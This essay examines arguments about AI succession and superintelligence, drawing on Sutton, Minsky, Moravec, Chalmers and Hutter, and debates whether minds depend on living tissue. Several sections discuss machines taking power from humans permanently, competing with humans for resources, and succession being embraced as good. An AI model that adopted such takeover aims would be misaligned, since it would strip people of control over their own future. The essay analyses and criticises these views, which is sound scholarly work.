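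Minsky's argument for improving minds relied on a review of memory experiments by Thomas Landauer of Bell Communications Research. Nobody in the experiments could learn and retain more than about 2 bits of information a second for any length of time. At that rate, a person learning for twelve hours a day would take in about three billion bits in a hundred years, less than a compact disc holds. Minsky concluded that a longer life isn't enough and that brains will ultimately need more capacity.

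This seems at odds with Minsky's own figures. He put the number of synapses in the brain at around a hundred trillion. Even if the brain used a thousand of them to store each bit, filling it at Landauer's rate would take more than 3,000 years. On these figures, people are limited by how fast they learn, which is a reason to want faster brains rather than larger ones. Minsky also wanted faster brains. He noted that events in computer chips happen millions of times faster than in brain cells, and imagined minds for which half a minute would feel like a year.

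Minsky called these future machines our children partly because he saw no clear line between them and us. He expected people to attach devices to their brains and eventually replace every part, turning themselves into machines. But he also borrowed Moravec's term "mind-children" for newly designed minds, and asked how many of them people should make and what they should know. The word "children" blurs an important difference between the two cases. Someone who replaces her brain piece by piece hopes to survive, but a new mind doesn't extend anyone else's life, so Minsky's argument from longevity gives no reason to build one.

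### Sutton's four steps

Richard Sutton is a computer scientist at the University of Alberta. He shared the Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, for his work on reinforcement learning, in which machines learn by trial and error from rewards. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that succession is inevitable:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
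2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

None of these steps depends on acceleration. The first is about politics and could be true even if technology stopped advancing. The second and third require research to continue, but slower research would only delay the result. The fourth requires machines that are more capable than people and have enough time to use that advantage. Minsky had defended something close to the third step long before. In a passage that *The Mind of the Machine* quotes, he called it unreasonable to expect machines to come close to human intelligence "and then stop".

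Doubts about Kurzweil's charts therefore do little to weaken Sutton's argument, which gives no dates. Sutton did give odds, though, in an interview that IBM published in Japanese as *AIに学習を教えた男によれば、人間レベルの知能は思っているよりも近い*. He put the chance of human-level AI at one in four within five years and one in two within fifteen. He also said that more computing power is useful but isn't the core of intelligence. His best-known essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, credits progress in AI to general methods that exploit ever cheaper computing, but he told Patel that this was an observation about the past seventy years and might not hold for the next seventy.

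Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, reported that Sutton wants to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses. On a Sequoia Capital podcast about the new company, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he estimated that large language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence, so by his own account much of the second step is still to come.

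Patel accepted all four steps, but two of them are open to doubt. Sutton's first step doesn't show that humanity can't refuse AI. Countries that disagree about most things still agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, so humanity can sometimes refuse a technology without a unified point of view. AI would be much harder to refuse, though, because it is worth far more to whoever has it. The fourth step assumes that intelligent machines will hold power themselves, but they might instead add to the power of the people who own them.

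Sutton concludes that the successors will be AI or "AI-enabled, augmented humans". The second group would include people who kept their biological brains and added to them, so all four steps could be true even if biological brains never disappeared.

### Whether succession would be good

Sutton (2026), in the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, wrote that people who see AI as an inevitable new stage in the universe's history should embrace it with courage and pride. But inevitability doesn't make something good. He gave Patel better reasons. One was that people have tried to understand their own minds for thousands of years, so succeeding would be a great achievement. Another was that the universe is moving from replication to design. Parents can produce intelligent beings without understanding how intelligence works, whereas designers understand what they make and can therefore change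 it. Sutton ranked this transition with the formation of stars and planets and the beginning of life. Today's AI systems don't fit his definition of design well, because engineers train them without fully understanding the result, somewhat as parents produce children.

Moravec was more dismissive of what humans would lose. In *Superhumanism*, a 1995 interview for Wired, Platt reported that Moravec expected robots to displace people as the dominant form of life but wasn't worried, because the robots would love us. Moravec also asked whether anyone really wanted more millennia of the "same old human soap opera". Minsky wrote that we owe our minds to all the creatures that lived and died in the course of evolution, and that our job is to keep their work from going to waste. On this view, the continued growth of intelligence and knowledge matters most. Many people care more about particular human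 lives, including their own lives at roughly the present length. When Minsky presented his ideas to several audiences, at least three quarters of the listeners seemed to think that human lives were already too long.

The main objection is that the successors might lack whatever makes human civilisation worth continuing. They might have aims we would find pointless or cruel, or they might have no experiences at all, in which case nobody would enjoy anything they achieved.

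Sutton's answer to the worry about aims is that children always develop values that seem strange to their parents and grandparents. He thinks we can choose whether to regard AIs as our offspring and celebrate their achievements, or to be horrified by them. Patel replied that kinship isn't enough. The Nazis were human, and people who expected the next generation to be Nazis would be right to worry about handing over power. Sutton said he finds the present state of the world "pretty bad" and is therefore open to change. Patel pointed out that a Russian unhappy with the tsar would still have had reason to ask what kind of change a revolution would bring before supporting it.

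Patel and Sutton are closer on what to do. Patel compared AI to children, whose parents shouldn't plan their lives in detail but should still teach them to be honest and to refuse to do harm. In the IBM interview, Sutton also said that AI should learn compassion and fairness from the example people set, though he opposes strict control. The comparison with children is weaker than either of them suggests, because a human child is born able to feel pain and form attachments, and teaching builds on that. A machine may have no such abilities unless someone builds them in. The way human values have changed from one generation to the next is therefore poor evidence that a machine's values would stay within the same range.

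Sutton also told Patel that any change should be voluntary. This is hard to reconcile with his argument that succession is inevitable. If nobody can stop succession, it will be imposed on people who don't want it.

The point about strange values also doesn't answer the worry about experience, because a child with strange values still feels things. Moravec believed that machines would develop a consciousness comparable to ours. Minsky dismissed the question. He thought that every supposed proof that machines can't feel assumes its conclusion, and that anyone who saw a machine think flexibly enough would "certainly think it was conscious". He may be right about the proofs, but people could wrongly think a machine is conscious, and if they had handed the future over to such machines, the mistake would be enormous.

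Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, accepted much of the forecast, but only as an account of what will happen if nobody intervenes, and he rejected the goal. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) traced his unease to meeting Kurzweil at a conference in 1998. He expected computers to become about a million times more powerful by 2030, which he thought would be enough to realise Kurzweil's and Moravec's dreams. He feared that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology would make humans an endangered species, and he denied that robots would be our children in any sense. He wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous lines of work, which would require the kind of worldwide agreement that Sutton thinks humanity can't reach.

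Brown and Duguid, replying to Joy, questioned the forecast itself. They recalled that futurists in the 1950s had predicted a small nuclear power plant in every home when industrial ones were barely past the planning stage. Enthusiasts expected this to end the power monopolies, while pessimists expected a nuclear apocalypse. The comparison shows that people who disagree about whether a future would be good can both be wrong that it is coming, but it doesn't show that Joy and Kurzweil were.

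Some people who build AI now combine Joy's dislike of the outcome with Sutton's belief that nobody can stop it. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, described a conversation with an employee of a large AI company who expected superintelligence to take control from humans permanently. He said he didn't prefer this outcome but could see no other. Teslo objected that even optimistic visions of such a future leave little room for human self-determination. Her objection applies even if the machines are conscious and kind and share our values, because people would still have lost the power to decide their own future.

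## Chalmers's argument that keeping pace means giving up the biological brain

Sutton thinks that machines will take over regardless of what people want, while Chalmers asks what it would take for people to keep up with them. Chalmers first argues that machines far more intelligent than humans will exist within centuries, unless something stops humans or machines from building them. He states each premise separately, so anyone who rejects this conclusion has to say which premise is false. He then argues that matching such machines would probably mean giving up the biological brain.

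### From brain emulation to superintelligence

Chalmers uses "AI" for machines at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for machines more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

1. Equivalence: there will be AI before long.
2. Extension: if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
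3. Amplification: if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters", meaning that nothing keeps humans or machines from using their capacity to create intelligent systems.

Chalmers's main argument for equivalence relies on whole brain emulation, a computer model detailed enough to reproduce a particular brain's behaviour. He argues that the brain is a machine, meaning a complex system whose parts follow laws, and that people will be able to emulate it before long. The emulation would behave roughly as a human does, and because Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour, it would count as AI.

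J. R. Lucas, Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose have argued that no computer could do everything the human mind does. Chalmers replies that his premises don't require AI to be a conventional computer. If Penrose is right that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, engineers could build a device that uses those processes too. This reply defends his premises but weakens his later claim about keeping pace, because a device that has to copy the brain's physics closely might not run much faster than a brain.

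The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield objected that neurons constantly adapt, so an emulation would have to include their chemistry. In his reply to 26 commentaries on his article, Chalmers answered that including this detail would take longer but would not be a different kind of task. He expected people to simulate cells and their connections very well by the end of this century. He allowed a second century for whatever else matters inside neurons and a third for the body and its surroundings. He admitted that these estimates "are not science".

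Chalmers had also argued that if evolution, a process without foresight, produced human intelligence, people should be able to do it faster. But Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that all intelligent observers will find that intelligence evolved in their own history, however rarely this happens in the universe. Our existence may therefore be weak evidence of how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. Chalmers then gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role and relied mainly on emulation.

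Emulation gives less support to the extension premise. Chalmers argues that people will produce AI by an "extendible" method, one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction isn't obviously extendible. Emulation isn't either beyond a certain point, because even a perfect copy of an average brain would have only average intelligence. But Chalmers argues that emulations would help researchers find a better method, since people could modify them or run them on faster hardware and in large groups. He also thinks machine learning might produce AI directly, and programmers can usually improve a learning algorithm.

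### Whether each generation can improve on the last

The amplification premise is Good's argument that intelligent machines will design more intelligent ones. Its key assumption, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, is that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10 percent more intelligent than the one before, on a scale where such percentages make sense, the 49th generation is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. If each generation takes two years to build, reaching the 49th takes 98 years. That is slow by the standards of most writers on the singularity, but well within Chalmers's limit of centuries.

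If the thesis fails, the gains can shrink from one generation to the next. In one of Chalmers's examples, a gain of 10 percent leads to a gain of 5 percent in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. These gains compound to a total of only about 21 percent, however many generations there are, so the machines would surpass their designers without ever becoming superintelligent.

Chalmers defends the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. A relatively small difference in ability allowed Turing to design a computer, while the average person designs nothing of importance. The comparison is suggestive, but Turing built on other people's work, and one person's leap doesn't show that more will follow. Chalmers concedes that he has no knockdown argument. He thinks his case may depend largely on this thesis, and he was disappointed that none of the commentators focused on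 it. The philosopher David Thorstad has since criticised the thesis.

A teacher at one of Chalmers's talks parodied the argument for an intelligence explosion. In the parody, a superteacher is someone we have taught to teach better than any existing teacher. Since training teachers is a kind of teaching, a superteacher could train even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this to happen. Chalmers suggests that the capacity of the pupils' brains would limit the gains, whereas machine designers can change the brain itself. He may be right, but Good's reasoning has the same form as the parody, so we need evidence beyond that form to establish that intelligence will explode.

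Chalmers shows that his argument doesn't depend on there being a single thing called intelligence, which some people deny. It needs only an ability that improves itself, such as programming, and another ability we care about that improves along with it, such as scientific reasoning. People would still have to show which abilities improve together. Chalmers finds the link more plausible for doing science than for being happy.

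### Defeaters and hardware

Disasters, shortages of resources, lack of interest and active prevention all count as defeaters. If the definition covered everything that could prevent superintelligence, the argument would be almost trivially true. Chalmers is wrong if superintelligence never appears because intelligence has an upper limit just above the human level, but his argument is unaffected if governments prevent it by banning the research. His conclusion is therefore mainly about what humans and their machines are capable of, and he predicts superintelligence only if no defeaters occur.

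Chalmers thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational, where people or machines choose not to go on. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter agrees in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) that disinclination is the most likely defeater, but he doesn't think it is very likely. Cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, told Chalmers they thought the government wouldn't try to prevent AI, because a foreign power might then build it first.

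The price of computing does not appear in any of the three premises. Chalmers thinks the biggest bottleneck is software, because researchers have to find the right algorithms, and that hardware trends are a poor guide to when they will. In 2010 he wrote that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, but put the chance of it arriving before 2100 at somewhat over one half. A critical account of one of his talks, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, objected that "the problem is not computing power or speed". That is a fair objection to anyone who derives a date from Kurzweil's curve, but Chalmers had already made much the same point. In his argument, faster hardware is mainly a reason to expect the later steps to be quick.

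### The speed explosion

Chalmers keeps the intelligence explosion separate from the speed explosion, an idea he traces to Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a short version in *Staring Into the Singularity* (1996). Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years because engineers need two years of work to double it. Once machines as capable as the engineers do the work, two years of work at double speed takes one calendar year. The next doubling takes six months and the one after that three months:

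2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4

After n doublings, 4 × (1 − 1/2^n) years have passed, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. This is hyperbolic growth.

| Doublings | Time since machines matched human engineers | Speed compared with human engineers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 2 |
| 2 | 3 years | 4 |
| 3 | 3 years 6 months | 8 |
| 10 | 4 years less about 34 hours | 1,024 |
| 20 | 4 years less about 2 minutes | about 1 million |

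Hutter notes that some physical theories, taken in isolation, allow infinite computation in a finite time, but that modern physics as a whole raises severe barriers to it. But a limit on speed would hardly change the timetable. If no machine could run more than about a million times faster than the first ones, the series would stop after twenty doublings, two minutes before the four years were up.

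A speed limit wouldn't stop an intelligence explosion either. Chalmers supposes that each new machine is twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent than the last. After twenty generations, the machines would reach the speed limit and be nearly seven times as intelligent as at the start. But at a million times human speed, two years of design work takes one minute, so the 29 more generations needed to reach a hundred times the starting intelligence would take about half an hour.

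These numbers depend on every doubling taking the same amount of work. If each doubling took twice as much work as the last, the extra work would cancel the extra speed, and every doubling would take two calendar years, as it did when humans were in charge. The series also leaves out any step that takes a fixed amount of calendar time, such as building a factory.

Early readers saw some of these problems. Hanson (1996), in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, a message to a mailing list, objected that computer power isn't the same as smartness. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, later wrote that his own series was only an illustration of positive feedback and that nothing justified assuming the doubling time would stay the same forever. He still expected explosive growth, and thought the series left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and gains in intelligence.

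Chalmers thinks that even if intelligence had a limit not far above the human level, speed could do much to make up for it. In his reply to the commentators, he imagines a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved with hundreds of geniuses in five years. It would have to work about 158 million times faster than the whole project, and it could speed up only the thinking, not the construction of the plants that made the uranium and plutonium. Still, a being that could do five years of such thinking in a second would be far beyond us for practical purposes.

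### Four places for humans

Chalmers weighs his four options for humans in a world with such machines from the standpoint of human self-interest:

- Extinction: humans no longer exist. He calls this obviously undesirable.
- Isolation: humans have little or no contact with the machines, perhaps because one group lives in a virtual world of its own. He compares this to a country that shuts out progress elsewhere, and expects many people to dislike it.
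- Inferiority: humans share a world with the machines as their inferiors. He thinks this may be unworkable because the machines would be so much faster, and that it threatens to make human lives much less significant.
- Integration: humans become superintelligent themselves. This is the option he prefers.

If "inferior" only means "less capable", these options cover every case, because humans either don't exist, don't deal with the machines, are less capable than them, or are as capable. But less capable humans could live in very different ways, as the machines' owners, fellow citizens, dependants or captives. Chalmers's reasons for rejecting inferiority apply much better to captives than to owners.

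In his commentary on Chalmers's article, Hanson suggested one of the better ways humans might live as inferiors to machines. They could protect themselves with laws and contracts, as older people already do among younger people who will overtake them. Chalmers answered that the difference in power would be far greater, so humans might have nothing to offer and machines might have no reason to obey human law. He pointed to what has happened when invading societies met indigenous ones. His answer is a strong reason to think that legal protection would be fragile. But Chalmers also says that the outcome depends on the machines' values, so he hasn't shown that a decent life as an inferior is impossible.

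Integration might also depend on those values. If the machines come first, people may need their help, or at least their permission, to catch up. Chalmers suggests that integration might happen because people had designed the machines to value human enhancement. But machines that cared enough about humans to make them superintelligent could presumably also let them live well without enhancement. Integration has a clearer advantage if enhanced humans come first, because they would then hold much of the power.

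The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed another way to live with a more capable machine. Humans would build an "AI Nanny", a machine somewhat more intelligent than they are that would stop anyone from building more until people understand the risks. Chalmers objected that a nanny is harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence, so a more intelligent AI would probably exist by the time one was ready. That makes the proposal difficult to carry out without worldwide coordination, but if it worked, humans would have time to choose among the options.

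Some people might integrate while others stay as they are, so an argument that integration is best for "us" doesn't show that everyone has to do it.

### What a large difference in speed would do

To a machine that thinks a million times faster than a person, one second of human speech would last the equivalent of eleven and a half days. If people took a day to discuss a decision, the machine would have the equivalent of more than 2,700 years to think about it. People could hardly share in decisions on equal terms, and might not be able to check what the machines had done in time to object. Chalmers is right to worry if a worthwhile life requires real control over the future of one's society.

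Other parts of life don't depend on keeping up. Two friends can go at their own pace, however fast machines become. Hutter suggests that fast machines could also slow down when talking to humans, giving them information only as quickly as they could absorb it. He expects this to last only until the machines' affairs become incomprehensible to people outside. Failing to understand the machines would not necessarily harm people, though.

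Hutter thinks the main danger is competition for resources. Humans can watch from a distance if the machines turn a fixed amount of matter into better and better computers, but if the machines keep using more matter, humans will have to flee and will eventually have nowhere to go. The danger to humans might therefore depend more on whether the machines keep spreading than on how fast they are.

The claim that life would lose its significance is harder to assess, because it depends on what makes a life significant. Most people never make an important scientific discovery, and that doesn't make their lives seem insignificant. It might feel different if no human could ever make one again. Chalmers allows that being inferior to the machines would be more attractive if they valued human happiness above everything else, but he would still much prefer to be their peer. His preference is reasonable,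 though it would also be reasonable to prefer happiness.

### Keeping a biological core

Chalmers argues that if we want to match nonbiological systems in the long run, we "will probably have to dispense with our biological core entirely". He accepts that integration might begin with enhancing the brain through drugs, surgery, genetic changes or implants. He thinks this can only be a first stage, because living tissue limits the speed of thought and the brain's design may also limit its intelligence.

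A simple calculation supports Chalmers on speed. Suppose a person needs ten hours to solve a problem, and an implant takes over nine tenths of the work and does it instantly. Her brain still needs an hour for the rest, so she becomes only ten times faster, however good the implant is at its share. To become a thousand times faster, she would have to cut her brain's share of the work to a thousandth, and to match a machine a million times faster, to a millionth.

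Hutter similarly expects the artificial part of an enhanced brain to grow until the biological part is "eventually superfluous". But someone could keep a superfluous brain as a small, slow part of a much larger mind, which is close to what Kurzweil expects some people to do. The calculation shows that a person who wants to match the machines can't rely on her brain, but not that she has to destroy it. Chalmers seems to intend the stronger claim, since he expects the result to be an enhanced nonbiological system.

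Giving up the biological brain might not be enough to keep pace either. If machines keep designing better machines, anyone who wants to remain their equal has to improve as fast as the newest designs do. Chalmers thinks people could survive even a change to a wholly different mental architecture if it was gradual. But a newly designed machine doesn't have to preserve any continuity with a human past, which could well give it an advantage.

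### People who don't want to keep pace

According to Chalmers's conditional, a person probably can't both match the machines and keep a biological core. Someone who accepts this has a reason to give up her brain if she cares most about matching the machines, but if she cares most about keeping her brain, she can conclude that she shouldn't try to keep up. To recommend replacement, Chalmers needs the further premise that matching the machines is worth giving up the biological brain. He supports that premise with the drawbacks he sees in isolation and inferiority, which people can weigh differently without being mistaken about machines or brains.

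Readers can easily miss this when they read the conditional on its own. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014), a shortened version of the 2010 article, opens with the sentence about dispensing with the biological core and omits the discussion of the four options that comes just before it in the original. The sentence still has its "if", but readers no longer see why anyone would want to match the machines.

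A person might also want to match the machines but refuse to replace her brain because she doubts that the resulting mind would be conscious or would be her. Chalmers is fairly confident that she would survive if the replacement was gradual. He writes that if he ever has to choose between uploading and "continuing in an increasingly slow biological embodiment", he will be happy to upload, as long as he can do it gradually. But his brain would become slower only relative to the machines, which is no loss to a person who never wanted to keep up with them.

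## The view that minds depend on living tissue

Chalmers is happy to upload because he assumes a faster material could do what his brain does. Some philosophers and neuroscientists think that copying the brain's work in silicon would take more energy and equipment than people are ever likely to have. Others think that even a perfect working copy would feel nothing, because only living things can be conscious. Better technology could remove the first objection, which is about what is feasible in practice, but not the second, which is about what is possible in principle.

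Both doubts challenge substrate independence, the thesis that a mind depends on the organisation of its parts and not on their material. Kurzweil, Moravec, Minsky and Chalmers need some form of that thesis when they describe people moving into machines. Sutton doesn't, because the successors he describes can be entirely new minds.

### Practical medium dependence

Philosophers call something medium independent if many different materials can carry it. Morse code needs only a difference between short and long signals, so people can send it with flashes of light, sounds or marks on paper. Many philosophers think that computation is also medium independent, and that if thinking is a kind of computing, it must be medium independent too.

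The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta (2026), in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, pointed out that this doesn't tell us what anyone could build. In principle, a Babbage machine (a nineteenth-century design for a computer with metal gearwheels) could run Microsoft Word, but nobody could make one big and fast enough. She therefore calls a system practically medium independent only if it meets two conditions:

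1. People could feasibly implement some formal description of the system in a fundamentally different material.
2. That description is rich enough to account for everything that researchers have found the system can do.

For the brain, she counts only cognitive abilities. Silicon and living cells are fundamentally different materials in her sense. "Feasibly" means within the laws of nature and a reasonable estimate of the resources available to people, excluding speculation about unrealistic new technologies. A system that fails either condition is practically medium dependent.

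A laptop passes, because engineers could probably build a less efficient machine from other components to do the same tasks. Chirimuuta expects quantum computers to fail, because no ordinary computer could match their speed. Artificial neural networks that model brain areas meet the first condition but not the second, because they roughly imitate the brain's electrical signals and leave out its chemistry. A model that included all the relevant molecules might meet the second condition, but running it would take too much computing to meet the first. Chirimuuta thinks no description of the brain will meet both.

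### The argument from scarce resources

Her argument has four steps:

1. A system that uses the specific properties of its material can process information more cheaply than one that ignores them.
2. Energy and materials were scarce throughout the evolution of nervous systems, so natural selection favoured cheap methods.
3. Brains therefore use a great many of the physical and chemical properties of living cells.
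4. A machine built from a fundamentally different material lacks those properties, and could reproduce their effects only at a drastically higher cost.

To illustrate the first step, Chirimuuta imagines using a forearm to send signals. If only two positions count, each signal carries one bit. If a watcher can tell sixteen angles apart, each signal carries four bits, but small differences are easier to misread, and the code no longer works with a lamp that can only be on or off. Digital computers are like the arm with two positions. Most of their physical properties play no part in the code, and engineers have to stop those properties from interfering with it. *The case against medium independence* (2024), an earlier version of the argument, gives cooling fans as an example.

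For the second step, she draws on the neuroscientists Peter Sterling and Simon Laughlin, who argue that most signalling in the brain consists of local chemical reactions that use little energy. Spikes use more energy, and brains need them for signals that have to travel far or arrive at a precise time.

Much of the evidence for the third step comes from the philosopher Rosa Cao's *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022). Neurons influence one another through synapses and through nitric oxide, a gas that spreads through the surrounding tissue. Astrocytes, brain cells that don't fire spikes, help regulate synapses and directly control some behaviours in fruit flies. Cells also signal with ATP, the molecule that supplies them with energy. An engineer therefore can't copy the brain's signals and treat the rest as a power supply.

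Cao remains a functionalist, but she thinks very few materials may be able to do what the parts of a brain do. For example, the brain's greyish-pink colour has no function, yet probably no collection of green materials could do everything a brain does.

To support the fourth step, Cao points to the enormous computing power needed to simulate a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond. Chirimuuta infers that a simulation with this much chemical detail could never cover a whole neural circuit, let alone a brain.

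Chirimuuta also credits the philosopher Paul Thagard, who argued in 2022 that information processing depends on energy and that energy use depends on material, so real minds depend on their substrate. But a computer that needs ten times as much energy to do a sum still gets the same answer. Thagard's argument is a serious obstacle to machine minds only if they would need more energy than people can supply or be too slow to be useful.

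### Comparing energy use

Chirimuuta quotes a 2025 review by Jamadar and colleagues, who estimate that the brain uses about 17 watts and a large computing cluster about 2 megawatts. They describe the difference as up to six orders of magnitude, but 2 million divided by 17 is about 118,000, or about five orders of magnitude.

These figures don't compare the same task. A brain serves one person, while a large cluster can serve many people at once or do calculations that no brain could do. If a cluster answers 1,000 questions a second, each answer takes 2,000 joules, which a brain uses in about two minutes. The cluster would then use less energy than a person's brain on any question that takes the person more than about two minutes. If the cluster answers only one question a second, each answer takes as much energy as a brain uses in 33 hours. The figure for the brain also leaves out the body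 that keeps it alive. The brain accounts for about a fifth of the body's resting energy use, so a whole person at rest uses about 85 watts.

Comparing single operations is fairer. Neuromorphic chips have circuits that imitate neurons and synapses. According to *Life-cycle assessment of biohybrid neural computing systems*, Intel's Loihi chip uses 23.6 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per synaptic operation, and the SpiNNaker2 chip uses about 10. Kurzweil's 2001 estimate of the brain assumed 100 trillion connections, each operating 200 times a second. At 10 picojoules per operation, that would take 200 kilowatts, or 1 kilowatt if each connection were active only once a second on average. The brain is far more efficient in either case, but people could easily supply that much power.

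Energy alone therefore doesn't rule out a copy of the brain's electrical signalling. Even a copy 118,000 times less efficient than the brain would need only as much power as the cluster, and such clusters already exist. Chirimuuta's conclusion holds only if including the chemistry would take vastly more power than that. She doesn't estimate how much more, but suggests that researchers work out how much computing it would take to simulate both the chemical and the electrical signals in one neural circuit. Without that figure, her argument gives good reason to expect a copy to need a lot of power, but it doesn't show that people could never supply enough.

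Putting living cells into computers wouldn't automatically solve the problem. The same life-cycle assessment cites an estimate that brain tissue uses about 14 watts per kilogram, rising to about 1 megawatt per kilogram counting the electrodes and electronics that connect the tissue to a computer.

### How much detail a copy needs

The chemistry makes a brain enormously harder to copy only if the copy has to include most of it. Chirimuuta acknowledges that neuroscientists haven't settled how much they can leave out, and she cites a 2018 study in which Arkhipov and colleagues found that an extremely simplified model of part of the cortex performed surprisingly well compared with a more detailed one.

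A more general reason to expect some simplification to work is that most of a person's memories and abilities survive even though the molecules in the brain change constantly. In a 2018 review that Cao quotes, Chirimuuta compared such stable patterns to the spiral of a tornado, which keeps its shape while the air inside it swirls, and wrote that the patterns wouldn't be obvious from descriptions of individual cells. A model might keep track of how much dopamine reaches a region without following each molecule. It would still include chemistry, but it would need much less computing power than a simulation of every protein.

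Brains also don't exploit every property of their material. A spike is an all-or-nothing pulse, so small differences in voltage matter little once a neuron has fired. Spikes use a lot of energy but carry signals reliably over long distances. Chirimuuta accepts that the need to control noise limits how far a brain can exploit its chemistry. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how much of thought depends on the finer chemical details, because an argument from efficiency can't establish this by itself.

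### Piccinini's and Drayson's replies

The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini thinks that neural computation is medium independent. He contrasts computing with pulling a cork out of a bottle. Corkscrews come in many designs, but all of them must be rigid enough to move a cork, whereas a computation requires no particular physical property. On his view, the relevant features of spikes are their rate and timing. He and Neal Anderson also argue that artificial neural networks perform computations similar enough to the brain's that studying either helps researchers understand the other.

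Chirimuuta answers that spikes can't be separated from chemistry, because they usually end by releasing a chemical whose effect depends on the shapes of particular molecules. She adds that a network can help explain vision without doing everything the visual system does.

The philosopher Zoe Drayson replied in 2025 that this kind of objection misunderstands medium independence. Nobody denies that the properties of neural tissue affect how the brain processes information. But to compute is to implement a formal system, a set of abstract states and rules, and any physical system with the right structure can do that. Computation in neurons is therefore as medium independent as computation in electronics. *The Medium-Independence of Computation, Neural Computing, and Neurotransmitters* (2026) describes this as a common view in philosophy of mind and contrasts computation with digestion, which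 depends on its medium.

Chirimuuta questions whether the brain implements a formal system at all. People invented digital computers to implement formal systems, but brains evolved without any such purpose. Neuroscientists make their models by leaving out most of what happens in a brain, so these models don't show that the brain itself follows abstract rules. *Two senses of medium independence* (Danielle Williams, 2025) traces part of the dispute to an ambiguity in the word "abstract". The word can describe a mathematical object, which has no material at all, or a description of a physical thing that omits some of its details.

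Chirimuuta adds that even if the brain does implement a formal system, that would be of little use if any other implementation needed a data centre the size of Asia. Drayson may well be right about what computation is, but a person who wants to upload needs a machine that someone can build. Chirimuuta's argument doesn't show that uploading is impossible in principle, and she doesn't claim that it does.

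### Matching results without copying the brain

A stronger objection to using Chirimuuta's argument against machine intelligence in general is that a machine can achieve what a brain achieves without copying how the brain does it. Her argument concerns the resources needed to make one material imitate another. Engineers can instead use the strengths of silicon, as they do in a pocket calculator. Chirimuuta notes that today's deep-learning systems may be medium dependent in practice, since only specialised hardware can feasibly run them. If so, engineers are already gaining efficiency by fitting the computation to the material.

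Cao distinguishes the result of thinking from the thinking itself. A chess move is the same move on a screen or on a board, but this doesn't show that the thinking behind it could occur in any material. The process doesn't matter to someone who only wants a good move, but it matters a great deal to someone who hopes to survive as a machine, because she wants her own thinking to continue, and a different process with the same results might not be hers.

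Current AI systems are strong evidence that many intelligent tasks don't require living tissue. Programs on digital chips hold conversations, write software and solve difficult mathematical problems without reproducing the chemistry of a synapse. Chirimuuta grants that artificial neural networks may already have an "alien form of information processing" that people may wish to call intelligence. Cao is agnostic or even optimistic about reproducing very specific abilities under restricted conditions, and doubts only that other materials could reproduce the full collection of a brain's functions.

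Chirimuuta concludes that human-like artificial general intelligence isn't feasible on digital hardware. She means a machine that gains all human capacities, including consciousness and understanding, by approximating the brain's own methods. A machine that outperformed people at every task would therefore not refute her if it worked differently from the brain or felt nothing. This definition makes her conclusion easier to defend but much less relevant to forecasts about what machines will be able to do.

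Evidence from present systems does not settle the question of consciousness. A program trained on human writing can describe pain convincingly by drawing on the many descriptions people have written, so its descriptions are weak evidence that it feels pain.

### Simulating a mind and producing one

John Searle argued that running the right program could never be enough for a mind. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and following a rule book that tells him which Chinese symbols to send out in response to those that come in. The answers might convince people outside that someone in the room understands Chinese, but he wouldn't understand a word. Defenders of machine minds often reply that the whole system understands, even though the person doesn't.

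Searle also distinguished simulating something from producing it. A computer simulation of a storm doesn't make anyone wet, and he thought that a simulation of a brain would likewise lack the causal powers that produce a mind. He didn't claim that only neurons have those powers. He thought an artificial machine could think if it had them, but that it couldn't get them just by running a program.

One reader, commenting on the online essay *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness*, gave a common functionalist answer to Searle's storm analogy. A simulated storm isn't wet, but a simulated calculator really does add. Simulating a brain would therefore produce consciousness if consciousness is a kind of computation, but not if it is a physical product of the brain. Searle's analogy illustrates this distinction but doesn't establish which kind of thing consciousness is.

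### Seth's case for life

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) tries to explain what a computer would lack. He defends biological naturalism, the view that only living systems can be conscious, though not necessarily all of them. Gardels (2026), in *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious*, reported that Seth won the 2025 Berggruen essay prize for a later essay on the same theme.

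Seth first separates intelligence from consciousness. He thinks people link the two partly because they see human abilities such as language as special and readily attribute human qualities to anything that seems to have those abilities. He adds that the idea of living at the start of a Kurzweilian singularity makes it more tempting to believe in conscious machines. These biases may explain why some people expect machines to be conscious, but they don't show that those people are wrong.

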